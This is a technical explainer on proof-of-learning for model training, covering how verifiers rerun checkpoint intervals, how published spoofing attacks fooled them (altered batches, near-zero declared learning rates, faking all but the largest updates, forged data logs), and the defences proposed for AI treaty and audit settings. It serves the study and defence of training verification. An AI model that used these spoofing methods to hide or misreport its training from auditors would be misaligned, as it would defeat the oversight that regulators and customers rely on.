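# Spoofing proof-of-learning when the prover generates its own training data

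## What is a proof of learning, and what must one for reinforcement learning record?

A proof of learning is a record of how a machine-learning model was trained, detailed enough that someone else can redo parts of the training and compare the results. The prover trains the model and must show how it did so, and the verifier checks the record. The record consists mostly of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that the prover saves at intervals, along with the data and settings that lead from one checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme for models that learn from a dataset collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of improving how language models reason, the model produces its own examples during training, so the verifier has no outside dataset to compare them against.

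Evidence of how a model was trained has to come from the training itself, because nothing in the finished model shows how it was produced. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a thief's copy of that list is identical to the original. Testing the model's behaviour may not reveal how it was trained either. In *OVIG*, a system for auditing outsourced training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with training runs to change a model's answers on chosen inputs, and the model's average benchmark scores hardly changed.

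### The record and how a verifier checks it

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step the trainer takes a batch of examples, computes how the model's error on them would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}(W_{t-1}; D_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $D_t$ for the batch, $\hat{L}$ for the average error and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Anyone who holds the earlier weights, the batch and the settings can redo the step. Jia and colleagues therefore define a proof of learning as four ordered lists:

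- the weights, with one checkpoint every $k$ steps;
- the indices of the data points in each batch, in the order of training;
- signatures of those data points, meaning hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data;
- auxiliary settings such as the learning rate, the model's architecture, the optimizer and the error function.

The prover encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have had it first. The hashes let a prover with private data wait to disclose it until the verifier asks for a particular batch. They act as a commitment, a published value that fixes the data without revealing it.

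The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the prover trained from scratch, these should be random numbers drawn from a known distribution, so the verifier uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how well the weights in each layer fit that distribution. In a small image classifier with ten classes, an average of seven training steps was enough to make some layer fail the test, when the model's accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof of learning, and so on back to a random start.

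Next the verifier measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest steps in each epoch (one full pass through the dataset). Steps in an honest run tend to be small, whereas a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a large jump between them. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, choosing one random step per epoch would have found a single such jump only once in 390 attempts.

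For each chosen interval the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, checks the data against the hashes and runs the $k$ steps again. The result, $W'_{t+k}$, will differ somewhat from the logged checkpoint $W_{t+k}$. That distance is the reproduction error, and the verifier accepts the interval if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the verification threshold. The whole record passes if every chosen interval does.

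A longer interval $k$ between checkpoints reduces the prover's storage but increases the verifier's computing. If the verifier checks $Q$ intervals in each epoch of $S$ steps, it redoes a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training. For the image classifiers, which trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, checking one 12-step interval per epoch would take about 3% of the original run's computing, but the prover would have to keep about 6,500 checkpoints. Jia and colleagues point out that saving one checkpoint per epoch is common practice and would add no storage. However, each epoch would then be a single interval, and the procedure as written would repeat the entire run.

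### Why there has to be a threshold

An honest rerun does not give exactly the same weights, because computers round and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds down at each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units, and the order of the additions varies with the hardware and software. Each small difference alters the next gradient, and the differences accumulate.

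Jia and colleagues measured reproduction error as a fraction of $d_{\text{ref}}$, the distance between two models trained with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights and data order. Repeating a single step of the ten-class classifier produced an error of about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps, from the same initial weights and with the same batches, produced an error of 0.955, so the rerun ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations lowered the error only to 0.569, slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. On a larger network it did not help at all. The verifier therefore compares short intervals and never the whole run.

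The threshold then has to satisfy

$$\max_t \, \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

so that honest reruns pass and unrelated models fail. For single steps these limits lie a factor of a thousand apart, and the inequality does not say where between them to stop. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few gradient updates, recalibrated for each combination of hardware, architecture, dataset and interval. The upper limit is a weak one. A checkpoint can sit far closer than $d_{\text{ref}}$ and still be off by much more than rounding could explain, and later attacks used that room.

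More recent systems narrow it in different ways. Su and colleagues run the declared training on several kinds of graphics processor beforehand, record how much the gradients differ between honest runs, and set the boundary at the edge of the observed range. Across ten processors, the boundary wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals when the training configuration stayed the same. They compare gradients because clipping and rescaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of the noise by replaying randomly chosen steps on the prover's own machines during the run, which reduces speed by at most 19% on models of up to two billion weights. The replay is trustworthy only if the prover cannot tamper with the program that supervises it, which is an engineering assumption in the fast version of the system.

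### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training step starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The trainer samples one or more outputs, called rollouts, from the policy. A program or another model gives each rollout a score, called its reward. From the reward, the trainer computes an advantage, the number that scales the rollout's contribution to the update. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

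Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used version. For each prompt $q$ it samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and it judges each rollout against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the policy takes only one update per batch of rollouts, the gradient for a prompt is

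$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{G \, |o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $|o_i|$ is the length of a rollout in tokens, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $t$ more probable after the tokens before it. The formula leaves out a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, known as the KL term. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop it too.

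In a group of four rollouts for the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", each rollout gets a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. If one rollout is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Weight per token, averaging within each rollout | Weight per token, averaging over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 20 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.0217 | +0.0108 |
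| 96 | 20 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0072 | −0.0036 |
| 112 | 40 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0036 | −0.0036 |
| 92 | 80 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.0018 | −0.0036 |

The fifth column follows the formula above. The sixth divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, a variant that *PrAg-PO* (2026) says most reinforcement-learning libraries now use. With identical rollouts and rewards, this change halves the push towards the correct answer and doubles the push against the longest wrong one. The standard deviation is also ambiguous. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$, as statisticians do for samples, gives 0.5, and the advantages become +1.5 and −0.5. If all four answers had been right, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula undefined, so the software needs a rule for that case. A verifier who guesses any of these conventions wrong will compute a different update from the prover's and may reject an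 honest record.

### What the transcript must contain

The training transcript is everything the prover hands over about a run. For one GRPO step it needs at least the following:

- the checkpoints on either side of the step, or of the interval that contains it, and the optimizer's state, meaning the running averages of past gradients that common optimizers keep;
- the prompts, with the template around them and the order in which they came up;
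- every rollout in the group, token by token, including those with low rewards;
- for each token, the checkpoint that sampled it, or a mark that it came from somewhere else;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), the length limit and the seed, the number from which the software derives its pseudo-random choices;
- the reward of each rollout, together with the code or reward model that produced it;
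- the exact rules for advantages and loss, with the KL coefficient and reference model if there are any;
- the loss mask, which marks the tokens that count towards the update;
- the division of rollouts into batches, and the numerical precision.

DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero shows why a proof of learning for reinforcement learning must record so much. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model was trained with GRPO for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The trainers generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them at random into 16 batches and made one update per batch. By the last of the 16 updates, the policy was 15 updates past the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one, and it limits the ratio's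 effect. The verifier therefore needs both sets of weights to redo such an update. The trainers also doubled the length limit around step 8,200 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

A single rollout sometimes contains tokens from two versions of the policy. In *RollVerify* (2026), a method for speeding up training on long outputs, rollouts left unfinished at the end of one sampling phase resume in the next under the updated policy. When agents use tools, their rollouts also contain text that no policy generated. The training setup in *VeriGraph* (2026) masks out the tools' responses so that the model learns only from its own tokens, and it sets the mask to zero for the whole rollout if the agent never submitted an answer or no tool call succeeded. The reward function can also change during training. R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with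 the known solution or running code against test cases, but *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which the reward model keeps training alongside the policy. A transcript of such a run must include checkpoints of the reward model.

Parts of the original protocol don't carry over well to reinforcement learning on a language model. The test for random initial weights is useless because training normally starts from a pretrained model, so the proof has to depend on a proof for that model. The upper limit for the threshold is probably lower too, because two independent runs from the same base model start with the same weights and should end much closer together than two models trained from scratch.

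A larger change is that some of the data does not exist before training begins. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, an index points to an item in a pre-existing dataset. The prompts of a reinforcement-learning run can be indexed this way, but the rollouts cannot. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes offline sampling, where all outputs come from the initial model, from online sampling, where they come from the current policy. A prover who samples offline could publish a hash of the whole collection before the first update. GRPO samples online, so each batch of rollouts exists only after the preceding updates. A verifier with a complete transcript can still redo the update and confirm that these rollouts, with these rewards, turn one checkpoint into the next, but this does not show that the policy generated the rollouts, because the same rollouts would give the same result whatever their source.

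### What a dishonest prover might want

A spoof is a record that passes verification even though the training run did not happen as recorded. A prover might spoof to claim work it never did or to hide what it actually did, and these two aims call for different defences.

Jia and colleagues were concerned with false claims of work in two situations. In an ownership dispute, someone who has stolen a model says they trained it. In outsourced training, a contractor wants payment for computation it skipped. The thief in their analysis has the final weights and the full dataset but not the random choices of the original run. Under their definition, a spoof is dishonest only if it takes less work than the honest training did. Someone who repeats the whole training to obtain a valid record has gained nothing by the theft, so the protocol succeeds if forging takes at least as much work as training.

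*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses the other aim, which is to give a false account of training that really took place. It considers how a government could regulate its own companies, or how states could regulate one another under a treaty. In the proposal, AI chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments, inspectors examine a sample of the chips, and the prover must supply a transcript that leads to each snapshot. The inspectors can then check the transcript against the rules, which might concern the total computing power, the content of the data or, in one of Shavit's examples, the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning.

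This prover is harder to deal with than a thief because it holds the true transcript and can use it to build a false one. It may also be willing to spend more than the original training cost. A state that wants a forbidden model might well pay double to keep it undetected, so making forgery as expensive as training is no longer enough. Shavit therefore defines a spoof by how far the reported data or settings differ from the real ones, and asks for a protocol under which no forger can produce an accepted false transcript within a given amount of computation. He left finding such a protocol as an open problem.

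Later proposals for AI treaties rely on the same idea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a verifier rerun training between randomly chosen neighbouring checkpoints, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning it in a data centre that both sides trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that verifiable records could in principle reveal whether a model underwent reinforcement learning at all, but that this fact alone would probably not be much use. Researchers may also misreport their training data, and Liu and Sharma designed their system partly to catch those who train on a benchmark's test questions without declaring them.

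Shavit proposes, among other defences, that the prover commit to its settings and data batches before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights a chip will happen to save. He adds that it is not obvious how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where nobody can know the training data ahead of time.

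## How were proofs of learning spoofed when the data was fixed in advance?

Researchers forged proofs of learning in the same year that Jia and colleagues proposed them, and a year later forging them took almost no computation. The forgers exploited the original protocol, which let the prover alter its training data, declare its own learning rate and predict which steps the verifier would check. Later schemes remove much of this freedom. Evidence on how well they resist forgery comes mostly from experiments, because proving their security would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

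### Why forging was expected to cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues sorted the ways in which a thief could spoof a record into four categories:

- Retraining-based spoofing reproduces the owner's record exactly.
- Stochastic spoofing produces a different record that ends at the same weights and in which every step is genuine.
- Structurally correct spoofing produces a record that passes the check although some of its steps could not have come from training.
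- Distillation-based spoofing produces a genuine record for a modified copy of the model that performs equally well.

An exact copy of the owner's record is practically out of reach, because rounding noise makes the number of possible paths grow exponentially with the number of steps. A thief could instead start from the stolen weights and work backwards to a random start. Each backward step means finding earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that satisfy

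$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}(W_{t-1}; D_t) = 0$$

The unknown earlier weights also appear inside the gradient, and no known formula solves such an equation for deep networks. A numerical method has to guess the earlier weights, compute the gradient there and check whether the equation holds. Each guess takes as much computation as a training step, so going back $T$ steps takes at least as much computation as training for $T$ steps.

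The thief might try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps. In Jia and colleagues' tests on a small digit classifier, the reproduction error grew quickly at learning rates above 0.0001. On their ten-class image classifier, a record made by going back 50 steps had an error of 0.048 times $d_{\text{ref}}$, the distance between two independently trained models, compared with 0.001 for honest single steps. The last weights reached going backward also failed the test for random initial weights by a wide margin.

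Jia and colleagues' claim about how much computation a forgery needs is a conjecture that they do not prove. It covers only numerical methods that run training backwards. It also compares backward and forward training step for step, so a forger who submits a shorter record than the owner's could still use less computation than the owner did.

### Altered data and closely spaced checkpoints

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, built their forgeries forwards. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give a wrong answer. They used similar optimization to change images so that training on them had a chosen effect on the weights. The protocol's hashes did not prevent this, because the forger alters the images before publishing their hashes.

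In the simplest attack by Zhang and colleagues, which they called a strawman, the forger trains a new model for a while and then jumps to the stolen weights with one altered batch. It worked badly on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The forgery took about as long to make as an honest record and had a reproduction error of 0.28, compared with 0.033 for the honest one.

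Their more successful attack exploits the verification threshold $\delta$. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and two neighbouring checkpoints are 0.05 apart. If the verifier's rerun leaves the weights unchanged, it ends 0.05 from the logged checkpoint and the interval passes. The altered data therefore only has to produce a very small update. On CIFAR-10, the alterations reduced the squared length of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12.

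A forged record of this kind still needs initial weights that look random. The statistical test checks which values occur in a layer but not their positions, so Zhang and colleagues could find initial weights that passed the test and were unusually close to the stolen model.

By their count, each forged step takes 31 gradient computations. An honest run of 78,000 steps takes 78,000, so a forgery needs less computation if it has fewer than about 2,516 steps. They also tried a faster version that alters all the batches in an interval together. The table gives the record lengths at which each version succeeded, meaning the forgery passed and took less time than honest training.

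| Dataset | Steps in the honest record | Steps in the forgery, batches altered one at a time | Steps in the forgery, batches altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The attack also worked when the forger used half of CIFAR-10 and the honest prover used the other half, so a verifier who compared the two datasets would not find that one was an altered copy of the other. Zhang and colleagues concede that a verifier who knows the true dataset can easily defeat the attack by checking the submitted data against it. They assume the verifier has no copy of that dataset, as when two hospitals share patient records and later both claim the same model.

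### Did the attack depend on a lenient verifier?

The group that had proposed the protocol tried to reproduce these results but could not get the single-jump attack to converge (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). They suggest that changing an image can produce only a tiny part of the space of possible updates. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to the model they used, ResNet-20, consists of about 270,000 numbers that can take any value.

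This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and it is weaker for a whole batch. The experiments used batches of 128 images, which contain 393,216 numbers, more than the update does. The argument fits the CIFAR-100 model better, since that model is a ResNet-50 with more than 20 million weights. It also concerns images, so a prover that writes its own text is a separate case.

Fang and colleagues accept that the attack with closely spaced checkpoints can work, but only if the verifier is lenient. Gradients rarely reach zero, partly because software adds small constants to keep calculations stable, so the attack needs a fairly large threshold. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used intervals of $k = 100$ steps and a threshold of 0.1, which lets the weights be off by a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues made both settings ten times smaller, the attack no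 longer converged. They argue that the verifier should choose the interval, so that a forger cannot count on a long one.

Shorter checkpoint intervals require more storage, however. For a run of 78,000 steps, reducing the interval from 100 steps to 10 raises the number of stored checkpoints from 780 to 7,800. The attack by Zhang and colleagues did not depend on an implausibly careless verifier, because they used a stricter setting than the one checkpoint per epoch (390 steps) that Jia and colleagues had said required no extra storage.

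The two groups also disagree about how much computation a forgery takes. Zhang and colleagues count each round of altering a batch as three gradient computations. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and put a round at 43 forward passes (runs of the model on a batch), or about 14 gradient computations, since a gradient computation takes about as much work as three forward passes. With ten rounds per step, a forgery of 1,000 steps would then take more computation than the honest run, which conflicts with the running times that Zhang and colleagues measured.

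In May 2022, the blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* by Fang, Jia and colleagues raised another doubt about the attack. In the attack paper, the errors from reproducing honest training runs were about ten times smaller than in the original experiments, which suggested that Zhang and colleagues had created and checked their records on the same machine. The post concluded that the protocol's weaknesses were easy to fix if the owner published hashes of the training data and kept the data itself secret. The group's next attacks worked without the owner's data, which showed that this conclusion was too optimistic.

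### Two cheaper spoofs

The verifier reruns training with the settings the prover declares, and the original protocol cannot check whether those settings are the real ones. In what Fang and colleagues call the infinitesimal update attack, the forger declares a learning rate close to zero. The rerun then barely moves the weights, whatever the data, so the forger can use random data. If consecutive logged checkpoints are also much closer together than the verification threshold, every interval passes.

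The forger does no training and only fills in checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights, which takes at most one forward pass per interval. An honest interval of 100 steps takes as much compute as about 300 forward passes. Fang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a verifier that reran every interval with a threshold of 0.008. The forgeries passed easily, with consistently smaller errors than those of the earlier attack. More checking would not have helped, since the verifier already reran every interval. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either, because the forger can always make the steps smaller, while honest steps start to fail.

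The other attack exploits the rule of checking only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch. A prover that knows $Q$ can include $Q$ large, genuine updates per epoch and fake the rest. In experiments with $Q = 5$, the verifier checked only genuine updates. If the record contains a checkpoint for each of the 390 steps in an epoch, the attack takes about 1.04 forward passes per step by Fang and colleagues' compute formula, compared with three for honest training.

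Jia and colleagues had warned about this weakness in their original paper. They suggested using a larger $Q$, adding some random checks, or measuring the model's accuracy from time to time, since very large updates would probably damage the model.

### A threshold that scales with the step

A fixed threshold fails because it ignores how far the weights were supposed to move. Let $g$ be the movement between two logged checkpoints and $g'$ the movement in the verifier's rerun from the same starting point. The reproduction error is the length of $g - g'$. Fang and colleagues propose to accept the interval only if

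$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \, \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the verifier chooses. Suppose that a forged record shows a movement of 0.0004 and that the rerun, with its tiny learning rate, moves by 0.000001. The error is about 0.0004, twenty times below a fixed threshold of 0.008. With $\alpha = 1$ the limit becomes 0.000001, and the forgery misses it by a factor of 400.

The rule also limits the angle between the two movements, as their Lemma 3 proves. With $\alpha = 1$, the error must be the shortest side of the triangle it forms with the two movements, so the angle between the movements is less than 60 degrees. A fixed threshold sets no such limit and can accept a rerun that goes in the opposite direction if both movements are short.

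In experiments, the relative threshold rejected both the infinitesimal updates and the forgeries of Zhang and colleagues. In five runs, it never rejected an honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. Fang and colleagues write that the threshold stops all attacks known at the time, but they tested it only on these two. It should not affect the attack on the largest updates, because the steps the verifier reruns in that attack are genuine.

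A limit of 60 degrees is also generous. It stops a thief who did no training, but a prover with a real training run could still slightly misdirect many steps. A smaller $\alpha$ would leave less room for this, but the hardware and software determine how small it can be without rejecting honest provers.

### Choosing the steps at random

A verifier needs to check both random intervals and the largest updates. If a fraction $f$ of the intervals is fake and the verifier picks $q$ at random, it misses all the fakes with probability about $(1-f)^q$. In a forgery with five genuine updates per 390 steps, almost 99% of the steps are fake, so a single random check will nearly always find one. Random checks do badly against a record that joins two genuine runs with one large jump. Two hundred random checks would find a single bad step among 78,000 only once in 390 attempts, whereas checking the largest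 updates finds it immediately.

The combination works well against theft because a thief who wants to skip most of the training has to fake many steps or make a large jump, but it works less well against a prover that trained the model and wants to hide a few steps. If 1% of the intervals are false and none stands out by its size, the verifier needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

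The prover must also be unable to predict which intervals will be chosen. In OVIG, by Su and colleagues, the prover first commits to the final model and all stored checkpoints. The system then chooses the intervals using those commitments and a public random value that appears only after the prover has committed.

### Training that repeats exactly

The threshold exists only because rerunning the same training can give different results. Gensyn, a company that develops ways to verify outsourced machine-learning work, removes these differences in Verde, the system described in *Verde Verification System In Production*. Its software fixes the order of operations in common calculations such as matrix multiplication, so that different types of hardware produce bit-for-bit identical results. The verifier can then set the threshold to zero and reject checkpoints that are merely close to the rerun,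 so closely spaced checkpoints and tiny learning rates no longer help a forger.

Exact results also make it possible to settle disputes with little computation. In the basic version of Verde, two providers carry out the same task and publish hashes of every training step. If their results differ, a referee uses the hashes to search for the first step where they disagree, halving the range each time. For 78,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons. The referee then finds the first differing operation within that step in the same way and runs only that operation. The method assumes that at least one provider is honest, and it doubles the computation needed for training. Gensyn also describes a version that takes less computation, in which one provider trains and commits to its checkpoints and another reruns a single interval chosen at random. A penalty much larger than the payment for the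 job is meant to deter cheating.

Another way to get exact results is to record how the trainer rounded so that the verifier can round the same way. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh published such a scheme in 2024. Su and colleagues, a rival group, estimate that its verification overhead is 4.75 times that of OVIG and that it needs about 1,150 times as much storage. Their estimate is for a task that suits OVIG, in which training changed only a small part of the model but the rounding log had to cover all of it.

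Repeating the training exactly removes the tolerance for noise but does not show that the declared data is authentic. If a forger could find data that led exactly to the stolen weights, the record would pass verification.

### What nobody has proved

Fang and colleagues looked for the assumptions under which the protocol would be secure and could not prove any of the three they found.

The verifier would need a threshold that accepts honest steps and rejects forged ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a smallest threshold that accepts a given share of honest steps. If one also assumes how forged steps are distributed, there is a largest threshold that keeps wrong acceptances below a given rate. If the smallest threshold is larger than the largest one, no threshold can meet both requirements. Nobody knows how to calculate the best threshold in practice, because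 the noise depends on the machine and its software.

The verifier would also need a sample of steps that is certain to include a false one if the record contains any. Checking every step would guarantee this, but whether a smaller sample could is an open question. The answer depends on how the training steps affect one another and cannot be determined from the size of an update.

Finally, knowing the final weights must not make it cheaper to produce a record in which every step is genuine. This is the stochastic spoofing of Jia and colleagues, and neither a better threshold nor exact repetition would detect it. Fang and colleagues tried several ways of doing it and failed each time:

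- They tested every training image to see whether a step on that image alone would bring a new model closer to the stolen one. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training.
- They created artificial data that should lead towards the stolen weights while also training the model normally. The two goals tended to work against each other.
- They used a specially designed optimizer that combined recent updates to get as close as possible to the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily but was still large after as much computing as the honest run.

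These failures suggest that genuine records are hard to produce with little compute, at least for image classifiers of this size. Fang and colleagues believe no method for doing so exists yet and expect one would come from advances in learning theory.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG changes the protocol at several of these weak points. The customer publishes the starting model, dataset, batch order and all settings before the provider starts training, so the provider cannot substitute altered images or declare a tiny learning rate afterwards. After rerunning an interval, the verifier uses the same batch to compute the gradient at its own final weights and at the provider's, and compares the two number by number. It then checks 23 percentiles of the differences against limits measured in honest runs. The higher percentiles would show a large change to a few weights, which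 a single overall distance could miss.

Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. OVIG detected every case in the intervals it checked. With one-step intervals, the differences exceeded the limits by average factors of 700 to 2 million.

Another test used a provider that knows the limits and stays within them. It changes the normal gradient by adding a push towards a chosen wrong answer, as strong as the check allows. The targets were inputs on which the model was already close to changing its answer. With no check, the attack succeeded on 86% of targets for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and on all targets for two classifiers. It never succeeded against OVIG. The table shows its success rate against a check on the distance between weights,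 as in the original protocol.

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals accumulate more noise, so the weight check has to allow larger differences, and the attacker can use all of that allowance. The check in this comparison had a fixed limit, so the results do not show how well the relative threshold of Fang and colleagues would have worked.

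OVIG can store far fewer checkpoints because it tolerates long intervals between them. For a run of a million steps, lengthening the intervals from one step to 2,000 reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB (a TiB is 1,024 GiB). A committee of five verifiers that checked 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation. These figures are for training a single part of Qwen3-4B, containing about 25 million weights. Training the whole model would need much more storage.

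A provider who tampers with only one interval also has a 95% chance of escaping if the committee checks 5% of them. OVIG therefore requires a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee rejects its work. Su and colleagues calculate that $493 would be enough to deter cheating in their example, or $2,436 if the committee checked only 1%. These figures depend on how much the provider gains by cheating, so a deposit might deter a contractor who wants to save on computing but is unlikely to deter a state that wants to hide a forbidden training run.

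Limits measured on one task can be wrong for another. Limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on a dataset of general instructions. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer's stored state, which many common training methods use in every update. The most restrictive condition for reinforcement learning is that the customer must publish the training data in advance, which is impossible for rollouts.

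## What stops a prover from declaring data it did not train on?

A prover that really trained its model can still lie about the data, perhaps to hide pirated books, patient records or a benchmark's test questions. It already has genuine checkpoints, so it only needs other data that seems to lead from each checkpoint to the next. Different batches can produce nearly the same update, but published forgeries usually differ from the real update by much more than rounding could explain. Other checks look for traces of the declared data in the weights and expose several kinds of false record with little computation. None of these checks reliably finds a small amount of undeclared data.

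### Different batches with nearly the same update

The problem came up in research on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model. Privacy law may require this when a person withdraws consent. The reliable method is to retrain without the data, but that takes a lot of computation, so a company might pretend to have done it. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded that a proof of learning that never mentions the withdrawn data would not show that the company had retrained, because the company could take the log of the original run and replace the batches that contain the data.

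They call this property forgeability. Suppose that a log contains checkpoints $W_t$ and batches from a dataset $D$. Another dataset $D'$ forges $D$ if, for every step, it contains a batch $B'_t$ with

$$\| W_{t+1} - g(W_t, B'_t) \| \le \varepsilon$$

where $g$ stands for one training step. The checkpoints stay the same and only the declared data changes. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the verification threshold, the false log passes.

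Such batches exist because an update averages over many examples. Let $\mu$ be the average update that a single example would cause and $\sigma^2$ the total variance around it. For a batch of $b$ independently drawn examples, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/b$, and the chance that the batch's update lies $\varepsilon$ or more from $\mu$ is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. If the updates from two batches both lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. So as the batches grow, the chance that one dataset forges the other approaches 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

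The proof assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a prover that trained on chemistry papers and declares cooking recipes.

Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, by removing one image from the log. For batches of 1,000 images, the replacement batches reproduced the logged checkpoint with an error of only about $10^{-6}$. When they drew all the replacements from just 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They did not measure the error of an honest rerun on the same model for comparison.

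A company could also use a forged log to rebut a membership inference attack, in which an outsider examines a model to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) forged such logs. They report valid logs for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, the digit dataset, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They counted a log as valid if it led to a model close to the original and if standard membership tests gave the same answers for both models. This standard is easier to meet than a verifier's threshold set at the level of rounding noise.

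The method failed for unusual examples. If an example pushes the weights in a direction that no other example does, no replacement has the same effect. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple case, logistic regression trained on one example at a time, where the example being replaced lies outside the subspace that contains all the others. Data that differs in kind from the rest of the dataset should therefore be the hardest to hide with this method.

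### How far forged batches miss

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four models: a network with 1,601 weights on census-style tables, LeNet with 61,706 weights on digits, a transformer with 657,758 weights on film reviews, and an image classifier with 5.74 million weights on CIFAR-10. They reran each logged step ten times and recorded the largest reproduction error, then applied the published forging methods to the same logs.

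With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the honest errors never exceeded about $10^{-6}$, and for LeNet they were near $10^{-8}$. Many trainers save time by using 16-bit numbers, which round more coarsely. In bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits than float16, the other common 16-bit format, LeNet's honest error reached $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The table compares the forging error with the largest honest error in the same format.

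| What the forger replaces | 32-bit numbers and float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every example in the batch | At least 10,000 times larger | About 100 times larger |
| One example in the batch | About 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger | About the same size to 10 times larger |

A verifier that sets its threshold at the level of the honest errors would catch anyone who replaced whole batches. Replacing single examples is harder to detect, particularly in bfloat16, which is a common format for training large language models. The formula for one step shows why. If a forger replaces example $x$ with $x'$ in a batch of $b$, the update changes by

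$$\frac{\eta}{b}\left(\nabla \ell(x) - \nabla \ell(x')\right)$$

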